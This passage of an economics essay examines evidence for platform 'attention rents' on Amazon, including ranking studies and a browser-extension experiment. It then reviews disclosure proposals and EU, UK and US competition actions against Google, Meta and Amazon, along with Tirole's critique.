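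Jürgensmeier and Skiera also controlled for how well a product sells. Strong sales are a legitimate reason for a high position, but controlling for them may also hide some favouritism, because products sell more after Amazon displays them prominently. The study left out sponsored places, and about a quarter of the Amazon-brand listings that the American shoppers saw were sponsored.

Waldfogel's stronger evidence is a change over time. In September 2023 the EU named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably. About two months later the advantage of Amazon's brands fell abruptly from 30 positions to 20, while other major brands stayed where they were. A brand's hidden appeal rarely changes that fast, so Amazon had very likely changed its search results. It's less clear that the EU caused this, because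 the advantage also fell outside Europe and the US Federal Trade Commission had sued Amazon that September too. Only about a fifth of the fall came from Amazon moving the same products down the page, and the rest came from changes in which products appeared.

### Hiding products from shoppers

An experiment can separate the effect of a product's position on the page from the appeal of the product itself. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) had American shoppers install a browser extension that changed what they saw on Amazon. One group saw the normal site, another saw no Amazon brands, and a third saw pages with the same number of products removed at random. The main results cover 1,579 people, who each chose products in six categories such as batteries and paper towels. To give the choices real consequences, the researchers selected one in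 three of those who finished and bought each of them something they had chosen.

When the extension hid a product, everything below it moved up for reasons unrelated to quality, so the researchers could estimate the effect of position itself. Position accounted for about half of the link between a product's rank and its appeal to shoppers, and qualities the researchers couldn't observe accounted for the rest. Rock and colleagues are therefore right that position steers people, but a study that relies on clicks alone could make that effect look about twice as strong as it is.

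The experiment also offers some support for the group's view of advertisements, although the team did not design it to test that view. Its estimates imply that shoppers valued a sponsored listing about $2.10 less than an otherwise similar unsponsored one. Yet 28% of the products people chose on the normal site were sponsored. Part of the $2.10 difference may reflect shoppers' dislike of the label.

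The results for Amazon's own brands are much less favourable to the critics. People who couldn't see those brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews. They did not search any longer, or visit other shops more often in the following eight weeks. Using a model of their choices, the researchers estimated that removing Amazon's brands altogether would cost shoppers 17 cents per search, or 5.4% of what they gain from each search.

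The researchers again found that Amazon ranked its own brands about six places above products that looked similar. But moving Amazon's brands down six places in the model made shoppers 0.3% worse off, because some people prefer those brands and benefit from finding them at the top. Real shoppers, unlike the buyers in the invented example of products A and B, disagree about which product is better, so a platform can favour itself without hurting them on average.

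The study doesn't answer every criticism of Amazon, because it counts only what shoppers gain and lose, while much of Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel's complaint concerns sellers. Its participants were frequent Amazon customers who shopped on a computer, and its model leaves out new products that rivals might launch if shoppers were more likely to see them. Fradkin went to work for Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.

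### Estimates in money

None of these researchers estimates Amazon's attention rent in dollars. Amazon's advertising revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2016 to $47 billion in 2023, but it isn't a measure of that rent, because some of it comes from advertisements that help people find good products. Yu comes closest to an estimate by modeling what would happen if Amazon replaced every advertisement in its search results with an organic listing.

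In the model, if Amazon kept its commission the same, its revenue would fall by 14.8%, while shoppers' gains would rise by 12.6% and sellers' profits by 14.1%. The theory of attention rents predicts this, and the 14.8% roughly indicates how much Amazon's income depends on selling places in the list.

But Yu expects Amazon to raise its commission if it stops selling advertisements. Selling them gives Amazon a reason to hold the commission down, because sellers with thinner margins bid less for the top places. In Yu's model, the commission rises by 4.7 percentage points without advertisements, so a seller who now pays 15% on a $20 kettle would owe $3.94 instead of $3. Shoppers would be 4.3% worse off than they are with advertisements, and sellers 8.4% worse off, although shoppers would still gain in nearly 40% of the markets Yu studied. In the 2020 paper's terms, Amazon would recover some of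 its lost algorithmic rent as network rent, because its sellers would still find it hard to leave.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that Amazon's current commission is the best one for Amazon. Yu also had to ignore the relevance scores Amazon uses to choose advertisements, which may make the advertisements look worse than they are. In the model, shoppers and sellers both do best with some advertisements but fewer than Amazon shows now, which supports objecting to the amount of advertising more than to advertising itself. Turning the percentages into a rent would still require working out what Amazon could charge if its sellers had somewhere else to sell.

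## What the authors propose, and how competition policy has responded

### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel are much clearer about what is wrong with platforms than about what governments should do. The working paper and the essay contain five main proposals, but none has the detail a legislator would need.

The most concrete proposal is a dedicated public body to assess platforms. Furman's panel had already recommended a digital markets unit to the British government in 2019. The authors also want regulators to look at how merchants and other suppliers fare, but this doesn't establish when a platform's treatment of them becomes unlawful. A seller whose advertising bill has doubled may be paying a rent, or may have better competitors than before.

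The third proposal is to use public purchasing and common standards to change who owns data. A city buying traffic software could require ownership of the data, and Barcelona put such clauses into its contracts in the late 2010s. Mazzucato and her co-authors call users "uncompensated data laborers" but don't propose to pay them, because one person's data is worth perhaps a few dollars a year. They expect the gain to come from services that put users first. They don't say who the new owner would be, which is hard to decide even for a single message, since it has both a sender and a recipient.

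The fourth proposal is an industrial policy for business models that don't depend on extracting data. The essay distinguishes between services that use a lot of data and services that exploit it. A map app needs a driver's location to suggest a route, but it doesn't need to keep that information to sell advertisements. The authors ask what a "post-advertising internet" might look like, but leave the question open. They don't specify a budget or a replacement for advertising revenue. Somebody would have to pay for search, and a subscription would exclude some people who now use it for free.

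The last proposal is to build more expertise inside the state, so that officials know which data to demand from platforms. It is the most modest of the five, and the other four depend on it.

Many reformers prefer two other remedies: data portability, which lets users take their data to another service, and interoperability, which lets rival services work together, as when a Gmail user writes to someone on Outlook. The authors think both would help but might not be enough. Their theory suggests why. Both make it easier to leave a platform, which should reduce network rents, but neither changes who pays for the top place in a list. In the earlier example of products A and B, a buyer who never notices that B is worse has no reason to leave, even if leaving is easy.

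### Compulsory disclosure

The most concrete proposal came later and concerns company accounts. Companies listed in America file a public annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In an essay for Project Syndicate, Mazzucato and Strauss (2022) complained that the largest technology companies combine so many products in these reports that regulators start almost from scratch in each case. Amazon, for example, reports its advertising revenue ($47 billion in 2023) but not its advertising profit.

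In *Regulating Big Tech: the role of enhanced disclosures*, an article in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues (2023) proposed that platforms should have to publish four kinds of information:

- the operating figures they use internally, such as the number of people who use a service each month
- information about free products, which ordinary profit-and-loss reporting misses
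- an account of how they make money from users' data and attention
- separate results for each product

The duty would apply first to "gatekeepers", the platforms that other businesses can hardly avoid, and eventually to all digital platforms. Mazzucato and Strauss had suggested a $5 billion threshold for reporting on a product separately. Existing American rules generally require a company to report a business segment's results separately once the segment reaches a tenth of the company's revenue, profit or assets. Amazon's revenue in 2023 was about $575 billion, so a $47 billion business falls below the one-tenth threshold for revenue.

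In their 2024 article, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato asked for the figures that platforms use to allocate attention, because monthly user numbers would be of little use for measuring attention rents. For a search for "kettle", these figures might include the share of the first screen that advertisements occupy, the share of clicks they receive, and Amazon's own relevance scores, which Yu lacked.

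The objection that the proposal would burden companies is weak, because it mostly covers figures they already calculate for themselves. A stronger objection is that anyone who knows in detail how a platform ranks pages can manipulate the ranking. The details most useful to a regulator would also be the most useful to spammers. A regulator could receive them in confidence, but then outside researchers couldn't use them.

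The SEC is also a poor match because it exists mainly to protect investors, who may well be pleased to learn that a company earns a large attention rent. Disclosure by itself doesn't change a ranking, but it would supply evidence that the 2020 argument lacked.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo regular independent audits and open some of their data to researchers, as the *Social Media Governance Policy Brief* (2025) explains. But these rules mainly address harm to users and society, so an auditor can check how a platform deals with illegal content without learning what it earns from each position on the screen.

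### The European Union

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further than any American law in regulating ranking directly. Google had to comply with the act's ban on self-preferencing from March 7, 2024. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission decided in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google had not complied. The decision covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games, including solitaire (PPC Land, *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*).

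The Commission fined Google €460 million for this and another €430 million for preventing app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). The threat of further penalties probably mattered more, because Google could owe up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day past a 60-day deadline. Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be around $55 million a day, and ten days at that rate would exceed the search fine.

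*Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the new layout of Google's European search results, introduced on September 8. A specialised search engine appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a row of hotels, airlines and restaurants, without the real-time prices that Google used to show. Google called this the biggest fall in quality in its search engine's history. Stanciuc points out that every figure behind that claim comes from Google, so outsiders can't check it. Compulsory disclosure of operating figures might have helped them do so.

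This is a real change in ranking, but Google's business model is intact, since its algorithm still decides the order and it still sells advertisements. According to Mehta (2026), in *Google Search is being forced to change*, the services that can now appear above Google's own include Expedia and Booking.com. These companies charge hotels commission and, like Google, are hard for hotels to avoid. Google complains that the new page favours such intermediaries over local businesses. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel's theory also gives reason to worry, because a rule against self-preferencing can move a rent from one platform to another without reducing what the hotel pays.

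Industry groups that welcomed the decision warned in their *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that it was still unresolved how compliance would work in practice.

Other measures under the DMA concern market structure. A week before the fine, the Commission ordered Google to share search data with rival search engines and to give rival AI services equal access to features of Android phones (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Better data may help a rival build a good search engine, but the rival can also fund it with advertising.

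The case against Meta, Facebook's parent, comes nearest to challenging the business model. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in 2025 for making users choose between paying a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. Meta later agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertisements. This limits how much data Meta can use for each advertisement, which is close to what the authors wanted, though advertisers remain the paying customers.

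### The United Kingdom

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) write separate rules for each of the most powerful platforms. On June 17, 2026, the CMA told Google to rank search results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" and to give businesses more information about how its rankings work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UK Introduces New Rules to Ensure Fairness in Google Search* (2026). Google must also give notice before it makes significant changes.

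Southern (2026), in *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*, reports that the duty applies to organic results, including AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages. The duty does not cover the paid places that produce attention rents. It could still help researchers measure those rents, because it makes it harder for Google to mask steering by letting its organic results get worse, and it gives the CMA a reason to check.

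The CMA also ordered Google to let users transfer their search data to authorised companies such as rewards platforms, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*. The order illustrates why the authors doubt that portability is enough. A person who trades their search history for points gains a little money, but one more company then holds the data, and Google's search results stay the same.

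A further rule would affect market structure by helping people choose a search engine on Android phones and in Google's Chrome browser. The CMA (2026) revised its proposals in September. Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that, as of November 5, the CMA was still considering the responses.

### The United States

The United States has relied on lawsuits. According to a 2025 article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, it was the only one of the three jurisdictions that had made no progress on regulating platforms.

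In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. In September 2025 the judge refused the government's request to make Google sell Chrome, but banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google may still pay to be the default. The remedy should make it easier for rivals to reach users, but it doesn't regulate how Google ranks results or earns money.

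In April 2025 another judge found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the technology that places advertisements on websites. The government asked the court to make Google sell its advertising exchange. A sale would change who runs the advertising auctions, but websites would still sell their readers' attention.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. The judge found that Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that the FTC had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly. Because Meta was not broken up, the authors' claim about "mini-Facebooks" remains untested. The ruling also shows a practical weakness in relying on antitrust, since Meta won by pointing to rivals that sell attention too.

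The FTC's case against Amazon is the closest to their theory. In its September 2023 complaint, the FTC accused Amazon of filling its search results with irrelevant paid advertisements, favouring its own products, and punishing sellers who charge less elsewhere. The court set the trial for February 2027. Amazon also agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over how it signed people up for Prime, its subscription service, but that was a consumer-protection case unrelated to ranking.

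| Measure | Ranking | Business model | Market structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU order on Google's own services | Changed in September 2026 | Unchanged | Rival services are easier to find |
| EU case against Meta | Unchanged | Less personal data in some advertising | Unchanged |
| EU order to share search data | Unchanged | Unchanged | Helps rival search engines |
| UK fair-ranking duty | New duty for organic results | Unchanged | Unchanged |
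| US search case against Google | Unchanged | Unchanged | No exclusive contracts, some data sharing |
| US case against Meta | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| US case against Amazon | Trial set for 2027 | Trial set for 2027 | Trial set for 2027 |

The record supports the authors' complaint that competition policy mostly leaves the business model alone. It gives less support to the idea that competition law can't address ranking, because the EU and Britain have both now regulated ranking.

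### Who has engaged with the argument

None of this is good evidence that the authors influenced policy. The Commission had already fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and it proposed the DMA two months before the essay appeared. The British regime follows Furman's panel much more closely than it follows the working paper.

There seems to be little direct engagement with the argument, and most of it concerns the later work on attention rents. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed two citations of the disclosure article in March 2025, though it misses much of what lawyers and officials write. Cory Doctorow, the writer who coined "enshittification" to describe how platforms get worse, discussed the theory in *Big Tech's "attention rents"* (2023). He was already a critic of the platforms, so this is better evidence that the theory reached sympathisers than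 that it persuaded sceptics.

The Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research body, published the attention-rents work as a book, *Rent in the Digital Age*, in 2026. Chernovol's review on the institute's website is not independent, because Chernovol works there. Contact with regulators has mostly been initiated by the researchers. O'Reilly and Strauss, for example, submitted a comment on draft rules under the Digital Services Act in December 2024, according to the *Working Papers* page that lists their research at the Social Science Research Council in New York.

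Mazzucato's broader work has drawn far more comment than her work on platforms. In their book *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi argue against her view of how much credit governments deserve for modern technology. That question is separate from whether Amazon shows people too many bad advertisements.

### Tirole's case

Jean Tirole, who won the 2014 Nobel prize in economics for work on market power and regulation, offers the most serious alternative. He set it out in a 2020 paper on competition in the digital age, before the working paper appeared. He agrees that the platforms have too much power, but doubts that the traditional remedies fit them.

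Break-ups worked best where the bottleneck was easy to find and stayed in place. When the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, it could separate the local wires, a natural monopoly, from long-distance calls, which were not. A platform's products share data and engineers, and they change so quickly that the bottleneck may have moved by the time a court has divided the company.

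Utility regulation is hard to apply to platforms. A regulator that caps a water company's profit can observe its costs over many years. A platform operates worldwide and has no single regulator, and officials usually notice it only after it has succeeded. Suppose ten start-ups each spend 10, nine fail, and the tenth earns 100. The winner seems to have made ten times its money, but investors in all ten only broke even. If a regulator caps the winner's earnings at 20, those investors will lose 80 and won't fund the next ten.

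Tirole is cautious about industrial policy but does not oppose it. He wants governments to identify the market failure they are correcting, let independent experts choose the projects, make private investors share the risk, and evaluate the results. In 2024 he co-wrote a report that urged Europe to learn from American agencies such as DARPA, which Mazzucato also admires. They differ mainly over the purpose of state action. Tirole wants the state to act only when there is a market failure to correct, while Mazzucato wants it to choose a direction even when there is none.

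The best reply is that a government can regulate a ranking without breaking up the company or calculating its fair profit. The CMA can ask whether Google ranks two hotels by the same criteria without knowing what Google's investors risked in 1998. Tirole could accept that, since he favours quicker and more flexible regulation over rigid rules. But this reply doesn't defend the more ambitious proposals. His objection to utility regulation is very strong against taxing or capping rents directly, because it adds to the difficulty of saying what a platform would have earned without them. It is also fair to hold the authors to his conditions for industrial policy, since they want the state to replace advertising but haven't said with what.

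### Artificial intelligence

Mazzucato and Entsminger applied the argument to AI in "Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest" (2022), a working paper with Marietje Schaake and Seb Krier. They argued that governments should steer the technology towards public purposes as it develops, and that they need their own expertise to do so. Mazzucato made a similar case in February 2025 with Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission. Her former co-authors have concentrated on disclosure. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) asked the SEC to specify which AI risks and failures companies must report to investors.
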